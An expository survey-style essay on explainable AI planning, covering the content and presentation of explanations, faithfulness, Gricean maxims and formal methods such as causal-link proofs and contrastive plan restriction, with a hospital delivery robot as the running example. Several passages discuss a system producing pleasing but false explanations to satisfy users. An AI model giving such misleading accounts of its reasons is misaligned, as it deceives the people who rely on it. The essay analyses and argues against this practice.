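# What Makes an Explanation of an AI Planner's Behaviour Adequate: Content and Presentation

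## Planners, plans and the two parts of an explanation

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner is a program that makes this choice using an explicit description of the world. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, lists the inputs as a model of the environment, the initial situation, the available actions and a goal condition. The output is a plan that achieves the goal when a person or machine carries it out. Engineers use planners in warehouses, air traffic control, search and rescue, and healthcare, where other people have to live or work with the plans. Explainable planning is the study of how to answer those people when they ask why a plan looks the way it does.

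A planner's model consists of symbols with fixed meanings, so a program can look up the facts and costs behind a plan, which nobody can do directly with a large neural network. Partly for this reason, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, thought planning was well placed for explanation. They saw deciding what an explanation should contain as part of the difficulty. An explanation's form is also a choice, because the same facts can be presented to a person as a sentence, a picture or a conversation.

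### The planning task

The standard formal definition, which Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, restate, has four parts: ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of facts, each of which can be true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. I is the starting state, and G is the set of facts that must be true at the end. A is the set of actions. Each action *a* has preconditions (facts that must be true, and facts that must be false, before anyone can perform it), effects (facts it makes true, ADD, and facts it makes false, DEL) and a cost c(*a*). Performing *a* in a state *s* that meets its preconditions produces the new state

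(*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*),

that is, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and whose final state contains every fact in G. The cost of the plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. An optimal plan is one that no other plan undercuts.

For example, a hospital robot at the pharmacy is already loaded with medicine and must reach a ward. The building has four routes, and the planner's model contains more information about them than a nurse on the ward has.

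| Route | Minutes | Planner's model | Nurse's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | door locked | open |
| Service passage | 5 | flooded | no such route |
| Lift | 7 | usable | usable |
| Ramp | 9 | usable | usable |

In the notation above, the starting state is {at-pharmacy, door-locked, passage-flooded} and the goal is {at-ward}. Taking the corridor requires at-pharmacy to be true and door-locked to be false. It adds at-ward, deletes at-pharmacy and has a cost of 4 minutes. The other three actions are defined in the same way. Only the lift and the ramp have preconditions that hold at the start, so there are exactly two plans. The lift takes 7 minutes and the ramp takes 9, so the lift is optimal. The example leaves out waiting and handoffs, which *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) counts as part of the mission because staff may still have to load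 the robot, confirm receipt or deal with a blocked entrance.

The robot takes the lift, and the nurse asks why. She believes a 4-minute route was open, so she thinks the robot has wasted three minutes. Her reasoning and the robot's plan are both sound, but they start from different premises. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) traces the need for explanation to two sources. The recipient may have a different model of the task, or may lack the computing power to check the plan even with the right model. Only the first applies to the nurse, because she can easily compare four routes. If the hospital had four hundred routes, a nurse who knew every fact might still not see that the lift was best.

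### The same reason in three forms

The content of an explanation is the facts, reasons and comparisons it conveys. Its presentation is how it conveys them: the wording, tone, order and layout, whether it uses text or pictures, and whether it comes as one message or a dialogue.

Suppose the content is that the corridor door is locked, that the lift takes 7 minutes and that the ramp takes 9. A screen on the robot could show this as a sentence: "The corridor door is locked, and the lift (7 minutes) is quicker than the ramp (9)." It could also show a floor map with a padlock on the corridor door and the times beside the other two routes. Or the robot could give the facts in conversation, first replying that the door is locked, then giving the two times when the nurse asks about the ramp. The nurse learns the same three facts in each case.

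A second explanation matches the first in length, grammar and tone but gives a different reason: "The service passage is flooded, and the lift (7 minutes) is quicker than the ramp (9)." The explanation is true, but the nurse was thinking of the corridor. She has learned about a passage she had never heard of, and the lift still looks like a mistake to her.

Two versions of an explanation can have the same content but differ in how easy they are to use. In cognitive science, Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, also, whatever follows quickly and easily from one follows quickly and easily from the other. Larkin and Simon worked through a mechanics problem with three pulleys and two weights, first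 as a list of sentences and then as a diagram. The diagram groups facts about things that are near each other, so a solver searches less for the facts needed at each step. But students who have never learned to draw physical inferences from diagrams get little from them, and a floor map may be just as little help to a nurse who does not read such maps.

Informational equivalence is a strict condition, and experiments on form do not always meet it. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) compared textual, dialogue and interactive versions of one explanation. All three started from the same flowchart, but each added information to it, so a difference in understanding between the groups could come from the additions as well as the form. The hospital map has the same problem, because an ordinary floor plan would show the nurse that the service passage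 exists.

### Where the line blurs

Researchers who build programs that write text have long used a similar division. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) separates "early" decisions about which information to include from "late" ones about words and their order. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) applies something close to this division to robot plans. One program compares two plans (28.20 against 40.35 in total duration, 12 tasks against 18, a cost of 0 against 3) and describes the differences in stilted, repetitive sentences, which a language model then rewrites. In principle, the first step determines the content and the second the presentation, but the rewriting also aims for brevity, so it may leave out facts.

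Content and presentation are most often mixed when choosing which reasons to mention. A planner's model can yield several explanations, each sufficient on its own. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) select and summarise after the computation, as part of communicating the result, and they want both steps to depend on the conversation so far. *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* examined older language-generation systems, and all but one of their builders had similarly combined deciding what to communicate with organising it into a coherent text.

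Changing an explanation's level of detail often changes its content as well as its presentation. The narrating robot in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) has three modes: an alert mode for matters that need the user's attention, an info mode that summarises without numbers or part names, and a debug mode that reports everything. A nurse who reads "7 minutes" for the lift and "9 minutes" for the ramp can work out that the difference is two minutes, but a nurse who reads only "the lift is quicker than the ramp" cannot. The two messages are therefore not equivalent by Larkin and Simon's definition.

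Vocabulary is harder to classify as content or presentation. If the planner labels the corridor door D14 and the nurse calls it the chapel door, swapping the names changes only the wording. But sometimes the recipient thinks in concepts that the planner's model lacks. For such cases, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, had users specify their own concepts, then used those concepts to build a partial model of the relevant part of the task. They tested this on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Changing the vocabulary in this way requires a new computation over an approximation of the original task, and the resulting reasons may differ from those in the system's own terms. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids the problem by requiring the user and the planner to share the names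 of actions, objects and relations from the start.

Content and presentation are also hard to separate when sorting the qualities of explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers on explaining machine-learning models, groups twelve qualities by their "most prominent dimension": content, presentation or user. It puts understandable concepts under content but suitable terminology under presentation. It also puts completeness under content and size under presentation, although shortening an explanation usually makes it less complete. Larkin and Simon's first definition gives a more usable test. Two versions of an explanation differ only in presentation if a recipient could infer the same facts from both. Otherwise, their content differs too, whatever the designer calls the setting.

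### Fitting an explanation to a person

"Tailored" and "personalised" can refer to three different adjustments, and a system can make any one of them without the others.

An explanation can fit the question. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations by whether they answer "what" and "why" questions, "why not" and "what if" questions, or "how" questions. When the nurse asks why the robot took the lift, she probably means "rather than the corridor" (a contrastive question), and the answer is that the door is locked. If she asks how the medicine could arrive sooner, the answer is that unlocking the door would save three minutes. Her beliefs and tastes are the same in both cases, but she needs a different answer.

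An explanation can fit what the recipient knows. Imagine a porter who locked the corridor himself and uses the service passage every day, but has not heard about the flood. He asks the same question as the nurse, in the same words. Telling him that the door is locked would be useless; he needs to hear about the flood. Many systems use a person's role as a stand-in for knowledge. Chakraborti and colleagues, for example, distinguish end users, the designers who write the planner's model, and the designers of the algorithm, but the nurse and the porter are both end users even though they know different things.

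An explanation can also take the form its recipient likes, such as a map or speech, or a formal or friendly tone. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, note that the information a system gathers about a person may concern knowledge, such as how that person solves the task, or preferences, such as favourite display colours. A system can adjust to preferences without changing the content. When a system makes all its adjustments together, their effects are hard to separate. For example, *Mind the Prompt* (2026) fits explanations of task plans to the user's profile, preferences and inferred cognitive state in one step. If its users did better than others, that result alone would not show which adjustment had helped.

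Fitting an explanation to someone's knowledge can also conflict with giving them one they like. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that participants favoured explanations they could readily accept given their prior knowledge or beliefs. Fitting an explanation to the nurse's knowledge means telling her something that contradicts her beliefs, but an explanation chosen because she would readily accept it might leave that out.

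### Standards for judging an explanation

An explanation can be judged by whether it is true to the planner, answers the question, improves the recipient's understanding or decisions, or satisfies the recipient. Each standard needs its own kind of evidence.

An explanation is faithful to the planner if it reports the reasons that produced the behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already understood the system would not need the explanation. Better performance by users cannot establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the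 answers with highlighted words and would do better, though the highlighting had no connection with how the program reached its answers. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the system itself. For language models, that evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can test it only through proxies whose conclusions vary across tasks and models.

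With a planner the check is easier. If we delete door-locked from the starting state and run the planner again, it returns the 4-minute corridor plan, so the locked door did make a difference. This shows that the reason is true of the planner's model, but not that the program's search used it. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds might return the lift plan without calculating how long the ramp would take. "The lift is quicker than the ramp" would then be true and a good justification, but it would not be why the program chose the lift. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, most work on explaining plans justifies the plan from the model and ignores the algorithm. Fox and colleagues add that the search is usually the wrong thing to describe to a user anyway, since "it got me closer to the goal" is uninformative.

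Proof can partly settle whether an explanation answers the question. Chakraborti and colleagues require that an explanation let the recipient verify that the alternative fails or is no better than the plan. If the locked door is added to the nurse's beliefs, the corridor is no longer an option, and the lift is the quickest route she knows. If only the flooded passage is added, the corridor is still an option, at 4 minutes. The proof depends on two assumptions, that she meant the corridor and that the record of her beliefs is right. Only evidence from people, such as surveys, interviews and logs of real questions, can support them.

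Researchers need to test people's performance to measure their understanding and decisions. In one study in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants watched a simulated robot cross a building and judged whether its plans were valid and optimal. They could ask for details missing from their floor map, and the reward scheme discouraged wrong answers. Most of them judged correctly. To attribute such a result to the explanations, an experimenter also needs to know how well people do without them, or with text that only looks like an explanation.

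Ratings are the right evidence of satisfaction, and the easiest for researchers to collect. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I understand this explanation of the planning algorithm result." Agreement shows that people feel they understand, but they may be mistaken. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on significantly raised their scores, but ratings did not differ significantly between those explanations, empty ones and none at all. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test performance.

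A false explanation can do well on every standard except the first. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that a method that learns what users find satisfying, without modelling what they believe, may end up producing false explanations. Suppose the robot's screen read "corridor closed for cleaning". That would answer the nurse's question, send her to the lift if she were going the same way, and probably satisfy her, but it would give her no reason to send for the key.

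## Philosophical and psychological arguments about what a good explanation contains

Researchers who build explaining programs have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) criticises this habit and draws instead on more than 250 social science publications. Miller concludes that explanations between people are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect one or two causes instead of the full list, and fit what they say to what the other person seems to believe. How good an explanation is therefore depends partly on who asked for it. This creates a difficulty for explaining a planner's behaviour, because an explanation can suit a person very well and still be false.

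### Contrast and selection

Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". He gives the example of asking why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. If the questioner means "rather than winning by conventional means", the answer concerns the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If the questioner means "rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer is that the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation in 1945. The explainer compares the actual case with the alternative, cites what differs and leaves the rest as background. The war with Japan was necessary for the bombing, but it cannot explain the choice of the bomb over conventional weapons, since the war was going on either way.

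*Explainable AI* (2017) reports the philosopher Lipton's argument that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases.

Often several differences remain, and people prefer the abnormal one. Suppose a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. The hammer seems a good explanation until we learn that the factory routinely tests its watches this way, and then a fault in the glass seems better. When Hilton gave people this extra information, they rated the hammer explanation less informative, less relevant and less good, but they believed it as much as before. In another case, a worker blames his factory for his lung cancer. When people learned that he smoked heavily and that the disease ran in his family, they also thought his explanation less true. A low rating can therefore mean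 that an explanation is false or that it is true but irrelevant, and a designer who collects only overall ratings cannot tell which.

### Answering a particular person

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first looks for the most probable account, then "tunes" it to the question and the hearer. For example, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 involved rubber seals that stiffened in cold weather. Drawing on this same account, the explainer should mention the seals to someone who asks about the shuttle's design and the cold to someone who asks about the decision to launch.

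People tailor explanations to their listener without being told to. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They tended to cite what they thought the listener did not know.

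Pragmatic theories of explanation include the listener in their definition of explaining. Peter Achinstein's theory, which *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) implements as a software tool, treats explaining as a speech act, an act done by speaking, like promising. The explainer intends to produce understanding by answering a question correctly. Achinstein refused to define a numerical measure of how well an answer fits a question, because the fit may depend on the interests and background knowledge of the person asking.

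Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, use a suntan to illustrate how the value of an explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. The answer works if Bob can infer that it was sunny there. It works less well if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, and he learns nothing from it if he already knew about the trip.

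The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors made this idea more exact by proposing that an explanation supplies information that would have made the fact less surprising to the recipient. But lowering surprise is not enough, as an example from Wesley Salmon shows. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Learning about the pills might make the outcome less surprising to someone, but the pills played no part in it. Similarly, "this robot usually takes the lift" might stop the nurse wondering about the route without telling her anything that the plan depended on. Harding and colleagues therefore keep the listener's knowledge in the account and add that "because" must convey a relation of dependence, usually a causal one. Bas van Fraassen had tried to do without any special relation of this kind. Critics replied that his theory relied on a notion of relevance that it did not analyse,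 and that a theory of explanation should provide that analysis.

### What Grice's maxims ask for

If explaining is a kind of conversation, the ordinary rules of conversation apply to it. The philosopher Paul Grice described four groups of them, which he called maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the other person needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
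- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and relation concern content, and his maxim of manner concerns presentation. Miller, following Hilton, instead groups relation with manner, as rules for how to give an explanation. The hospital robot example shows why relation, the requirement to be relevant, belongs with content. Replacing "the service passage is flooded" with "the corridor door is locked" makes the answer relevant to the nurse by giving her a different fact. Manner also partly concerns content, since an explainer can be brief by cutting facts as well as by cutting words.

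Adding irrelevant facts to an explanation, even true ones, breaks the maxim of quantity. It wastes the reader's time and also weakens the facts that matter. Tetlock and Boettger, in experiments that Miller also describes, asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, either 3 or 31. When the description included irrelevant details, the predictions became less extreme in both directions. The effect disappeared in a later study when participants learned that the details had been chosen at random. People normally give weight to such details because they assume that a speaker has chosen each fact for a reason.

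*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses contrast to satisfy quantity and relation together. Its program schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies and adds penalty points for each one it breaks. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for every missing nurse, and splitting up a nurse's weekly days off adds 3. When someone asks about an assignment, the program works out what would have happened without it and reports the undesirable result, such as a short-staffed night shift. It leaves out policies for which the result would have been the same either way.

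### Requirements written for machines

Designers of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosis, faced these issues decades before planning researchers did. Early systems produced explanations by translating their code, or a trace of its execution, into English. Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that such a translation describes what a program does but cannot show why doing it is reasonable. The programmer needs that justification to write the program but doesn't include it in the code. Similarly, the robot's model contains the fact that the door is locked but not the hospital's reason for locking it.

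*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists nine requirements, beginning with fidelity. It rules out sentences that a programmer writes in advance, because the program may change while the sentences stay the same. Filling a template with computed facts solves only part of this problem. If the hospital set its planner to save electricity instead of time, a template ending in "is quicker than the ramp" could still print two correct times but give the wrong reason for the planner's choice.

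Their own system, which advised programmers on style, fitted its explanations to the user's goals and knowledge. It recommended replacing one command in the Lisp programming language with another. The two commands differ in many ways, but the system mentioned only the difference that affects how easily people can maintain the program. It then defined "generalized variable" because its record of the user lacked that term.

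Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) started partly from Swartout and Moore's 1993 list of desiderata for expert systems. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, they specified four abilities for machines that plan and act over long periods. Their example was a robot that carries out a military mission and afterwards answers a supervisor's questions. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) names four open research issues. The table sorts all three lists.

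| List | Requirement | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Desiderata, 1993 | Fidelity to what the system does | Content |
| | Understandability | Both |
| | Sufficiency: enough knowledge to answer users' questions | Content |
| | Low construction overhead | Neither |
| | Efficiency | Neither |
| Abilities, 2017 | Explain choices made while planning, including the rejected options | Content |
| | Report the actions taken, at different levels of abstraction | Content |
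| | Explain how events departed from the plan and how the agent adapted | Content |
| | Communicate in familiar human concepts | Both |
| Open issues, 2019 | Generate a record of alternatives and reasons | Content |
| | Store it | Content |
| | Retrieve the parts that bear on a question | Content |
| | Communicate them, with no more detail than necessary | Both |

Content matters more than presentation, largely because a machine cannot report a reason it never recorded. Langley does not count a plausible rationalisation that a program composes afterwards as an explanation, even when the real decision procedure is too opaque to report.

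The tests that Langley and colleagues propose are not this strict. They involve collecting ratings of suitability and clarity, measuring trust, and checking whether people can predict the agent's later behaviour. As Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about faithfulness implies, a convincing but made-up explanation could pass all of these tests.

The same omission appears in IEEE P7001, a transparency standard from the engineers' professional association. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise its scale for end users:

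- Level 0: no transparency.
- Level 1: general information about how the system works.
- Level 2: the same information in interactive form.
- Level 3: answers to "why?" questions about specific cases.
- Level 4: answers to "what if?" questions.
- Level 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user's information needs and context.

A level 3 system would answer the nurse's question, but only a level 5 system is meant to give a different answer to the porter who locked the door himself. The levels rank what a system offers, not whether its answers are true. Winikoff and colleagues add a separate question about truth to their own scoresheet.

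A requirement can also adapt explanations to a group rather than to individuals. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires an explanation to help any representative of its target group understand the matter. If the group is "hospital staff", an explanation that mentions only the locked door fails this requirement because the porter learns nothing from it. Telling everyone about both the locked door and the flooded passage would meet the requirement, but each reader would get an irrelevant fact.

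### Questions about plans

Fox, Long and Magazzeni moved from general requirements to the questions that people ask a planner. They list six questions, each with its own kind of answer.

| Question | What an answer should give |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later action that this one makes possible, or a comparison if the questioner had an alternative in mind |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in a plan that uses the alternative, or a demonstration that the original plan is no worse |
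| Why is your way cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | A comparison on that measure, or the different measure that the planner used |
| Why can't you do that? | An argument, short enough to follow, that no plan exists |
| Why do I need to replan now? | What has departed from expectation, or why the departure matters |
| Why do I not need to replan? | Why the departure is harmless, or why the events were expected after all |

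Their discussion of the first question qualifies the claim that all why-questions are contrastive. In one electricity network, a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for peak demand in the evening, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. An engineer puzzled by the afternoon step may have no alternative in mind and may simply not see its purpose. We can always invent a foil, such as leaving the transformer alone, but the useful part of the answer is that the step prepares the network for the evening.

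The reply "Because it got me closer to the goal" answers none of the six questions. Fox and colleagues reject it because people ask for an explanation when they believe the system has knowledge they lack. The nurse already assumes that the robot's actions serve its goal, so the reply adds nothing. It may be true and relevant, but it breaks Grice's maxim of quantity.

The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues states formally what an answer should achieve. Let Π be the planning problem, 𝔸 the planning algorithm, and τ a property that the plan should have, such as being valid or optimal. Let π be the plan and π′ the foil. After a successful explanation the recipient can work out that 𝔸 : Π × τ ↦ π (solving the problem with that property yields the plan) and can verify one of two things about the foil:

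1. 𝔸 : Π × τ ↦̸ π′, meaning that the foil is not such a solution; or
2. 𝔸 : Π × τ ↦ π′, but π ≡ π′ or π > π′, meaning that the foil is a solution and the plan is equally good or better.

If τ is validity, the corridor falls under the first condition because the robot cannot pass the locked door. The ramp falls under the second because it is a valid route but takes 9 minutes, while the lift takes 7.

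The definition accepts some explanations that Langley would refuse. Once the nurse knows the times for the lift and the ramp, she can verify that the lift is faster, whether or not the program compared them. That is enough for someone deciding whether to accept the plan, but an engineer looking for a fault in the program needs Langley's stricter standard.

When a question names no foil, Chakraborti and colleagues treat every other plan as the foil, so the nurse would have to check every route in the building. Miller suggests assuming the normal case instead, which for the nurse is the corridor. The recipient then has much less to check, but the explainer has to know what she considers normal.

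Chakraborti and colleagues also let the questions continue until the recipient is satisfied, which can happen before verification.

### Whether a pleasing falsehood can be adequate

The false message "corridor closed for cleaning" would be a good explanation for the nurse if an explanation only had to clear up the recipient's puzzlement. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) addresses this problem by distinguishing non-pragmatic theories, which define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, from pragmatic theories, which define it as a good answer for an explainer to give to a particular audience. The paper argues for pragmatic theories in AI because users have to understand the explanations they receive. But it also asks why one shouldn't offer doctors a "hypnotizing explanation" if the aim is only to make them trust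 a program's diagnoses.

Some writers accept part of this conclusion. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) holds that an explanation need not be true to count as one, and notes that science contains wrong explanations of high quality. That may be right about the word "explanation", but it does not show that a false explanation is adequate for a nurse deciding what to do. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) asks for explanations that are effective, satisfying and "sufficiently" rather than perfectly truthful, but does not specify how much truth is sufficient. Merhout and Inclezan let the recipient decide whether an explanation is sound. The nurse is badly placed to do so, since she asked because she did not know the state of the door.

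A better reply is to treat truth to the planner as a constraint rather than a merit that a large enough gain in clarity or satisfaction could outweigh. Designers then discard the false candidates first and choose the one that suits the recipient from those that remain. Hilton's two stages already follow this order, and Achinstein's definition requires a correct answer as well as an intention to produce understanding. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, likewise makes fidelity the foundation for its other criteria. Winikoff and colleagues add the practical reason that an invented explanation can mislead and so be worse than none.

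Miller is less strict in one passage, recommending that a machine meant to earn people's trust give simplicity, generality and coherence as much weight as likelihood, or even more. This makes some sense for a doctor choosing between uncertain diagnoses. A planner's explanation program can usually check a reason against the model, so choosing a simple reason over a true one is harder to justify.

A pragmatist could answer that no separate truth constraint is necessary, because false explanations fail by pragmatic standards too. The false explanation about cleaning fails the nurse, who will wait for the cleaners when she should have sent for the key. But it does no harm to a visitor who never uses the corridor again, so the pragmatist would have to call it adequate for the visitor. The truth constraint rules it out for both, and a designer can discover this without waiting for anyone to be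 misled.

The constraint does not determine how far an explainer may simplify. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes that an explanation may leave out secondary factors if what remains is true, since this makes it less complete but no less faithful. A coarser description is also acceptable if it preserves the structure relevant to the decision and is presented as approximate.

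Both halves of this proposal have problems in the hospital example. If an abandoned bed and a locked door both block the corridor, "the corridor door is locked" is still true and still shows that the corridor plan fails. But when the nurse sends for the key, the robot takes the lift again, so the omission has misled her. If only the locked door blocks the corridor, the coarser message "the corridor is closed" preserves everything that matters to the robot's choice of route, but it omits the one fact that would let the nurse change that choice. Whether a simplification distorts therefore depends on what the recipient wants to do with it.

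An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, again in Miller's account, suggests that omissions can do more harm than inaccuracies. They gave listeners explanations of song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the most accurate understanding, though with a poorer balance of benefits against drawbacks. Complete but unsound explanations improved understanding more than sound but incomplete ones, but they reduced trust. Listeners liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification, yet a rule that only excludes falsehoods would allow these explanations.

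An explanation can also be faithful to the planner but false about the world. As *In Terms of Explainability* observes, a designer can make a provably correct model of a system, but any model of its surroundings is idealised. If someone unlocked the corridor door ten minutes ago and nobody updated the robot, "the corridor door is locked" is faithful and false. Miller describes work by Malle and colleagues on how everyday speech distinguishes "she went back because the key is in the house" from "she went back because she thinks the key is in the house". The second version gives her reason without claiming that the key is there. Similarly, a screen that read "the robot's map shows the corridor door as locked" would be true of both the planner and the world, and would give the nurse a reason to try the handle.

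## Formal methods that take the content from the planner's own model

A program with access to the planner's model can compute reasons and check them against that model, even if it has no record of what the recipient believes. It can trace what a step is for, force an alternative into the plan and compare the results, find conflicting goals, or find the smallest change that would make a plan possible. Each technique suits a different kind of question. None of them takes account of who is asking, so a nurse and a porter who ask the same question in the same words get the same answer.

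### Tracing what a step is for

Someone who does not see the point of a step in a plan can find it by following the step's effects forward to the goal. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turned this idea into formal proofs. Their program explains why a step is in the plan and why one step comes before another.

The proofs start from causal links. A causal link, written CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′), records that step *s* makes the fact *p* true and that step *s*′ needs *p*. The goal counts as a last step whose preconditions are the goal facts. The planner also uses abstract steps, such as "send the picture", and replaces each one with more concrete steps. DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) records that step *s* came from breaking down the abstract step *s*′ with a recipe *m*. Four rules then establish Nec(*s*), which means that *s* is necessary for the plan:

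1. If CR(*s*, *g*, goal) for some goal fact *g*, then Nec(*s*).
2. If CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) and Nec(*s*′), then Nec(*s*).
3. If *s* belongs to the task as the user set it, then Nec(*s*).
4. If DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) and Nec(*s*′), then Nec(*s*).

In one example, a plan tells a user how to email a photo from her phone, and she asks why she has to open the album. Opening the album puts the phone in album mode, which she needs in order to select a picture. She has to select a picture before she can press "send by email", and pressing that button is part of sending the picture, the task she set. The proof works backward from the task. Rule 3 establishes that sending the picture is necessary, rule 4 establishes the same for pressing the button, and rule 2 does so for selecting the picture and, in turn, for opening the album.

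Explaining one step of a large plan in this way could take dozens of causal links, so further rules move the argument to a more abstract level. An abstract step inherits the links of its parts, except those between the parts. Facts also need to be made more abstract. For example, sending the picture achieves two goal facts, that the picture is attached and that the email has gone out. Either would give a correct proof, but people don't send a picture in order to attach it to an email. A definition in the model combines the two facts into "picture transferred", which is a more plausible reason for sending it.

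One step may have to come before another because it supplies something the other needs, or because the recipe for an abstract step prescribes that order. An ordering may also protect a fact that one step supplies and another uses. If a third step would delete the fact between those two, the planner moves it earlier or later. Other orderings have none of these reasons, because the planner leaves unrelated steps unordered and a separate program arranges them in a convenient sequence. *User-Centered Planning*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, suggests telling users that they can change the order in these cases.

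If the planner is sound, every explanation that the program proves is valid. In these explanations, "necessary" means only that the step serves a purpose in this plan. A different plan might do without the step, and even within this plan another step may happen to supply the same fact. According to Bercher and colleagues, working out whether every possible plan must contain an action is in general as hard as planning itself.

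In the hospital example, taking the lift makes at-ward true, and at-ward is the goal, so the step is necessary by rule 1. This proof is correct, but it amounts to the reply that Fox and colleagues rejected, "because it got me closer to the goal". If the robot had taken the ramp, the same rule would have justified taking it. Tracing causal links is more useful to someone puzzled by a preparatory step, such as the engineer who wondered why the planner had reconfigured a transformer hours before the evening peak.

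Finding one explanation is easy because every chain leads to the goal or to the task that the user set, so the search never reaches a dead end. The difficulty is the number of chains, which can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their program on a plan with 26 concrete steps, which the planner had produced by breaking down 21 abstract ones. Given two seconds for each of the 47 steps, the program found every possible explanation for 37. The number of explanations per step ranged from 1 to 8,147, with an average of 961.

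All of these explanations are correct, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Seegebarth and colleagues suggest considering length, the importance of the steps mentioned, and whether the user has seen those steps before, but they leave measuring quality to later work. They also suggest skipping links that a user can fill in herself. This technically breaks the proof, so the guarantee no longer covers the message the user reads.

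The method produces what Seegebarth and colleagues call a "raw explanation", which a separate program has to turn into text, speech or a picture. Bercher and colleagues used fixed sentence patterns such as "This provides that …, needed to …" in an assistant that helps people connect a home theatre. They left out the rules for moving between levels of abstraction, which they expected users to find obvious. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a tool based on the same method, translates the proofs into English or German.

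### Forcing the alternative into the plan

When a person has an alternative in mind, a program can make the planner use it and show what happens. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. The person asks a contrastive question, such as why the plan does not use the ramp.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint φ on plans, in this case "the plan uses the ramp".
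3. It adds the constraint to the planner's model Π. Any plan for the restricted model, written Π × φ, is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ.
4. The original planner solves the restricted model, and a separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The person sees the two plans side by side and can ask another question, which may add a further constraint.

The program accepts seven forms of question. A user can ask why an action is missing, why it is there, why the plan uses it instead of another action, or why it comes before or after another action. The other three concern timing. For example, in a warehouse plan, one robot prepares a shelf about eight minutes in, long before another robot delivers a pallet to it. A user might ask why this happens so early. When the program delays the preparation by at least eight minutes, the first robot is still at the shelf when the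 second needs to reach it, and the plan takes 7.5 minutes longer.

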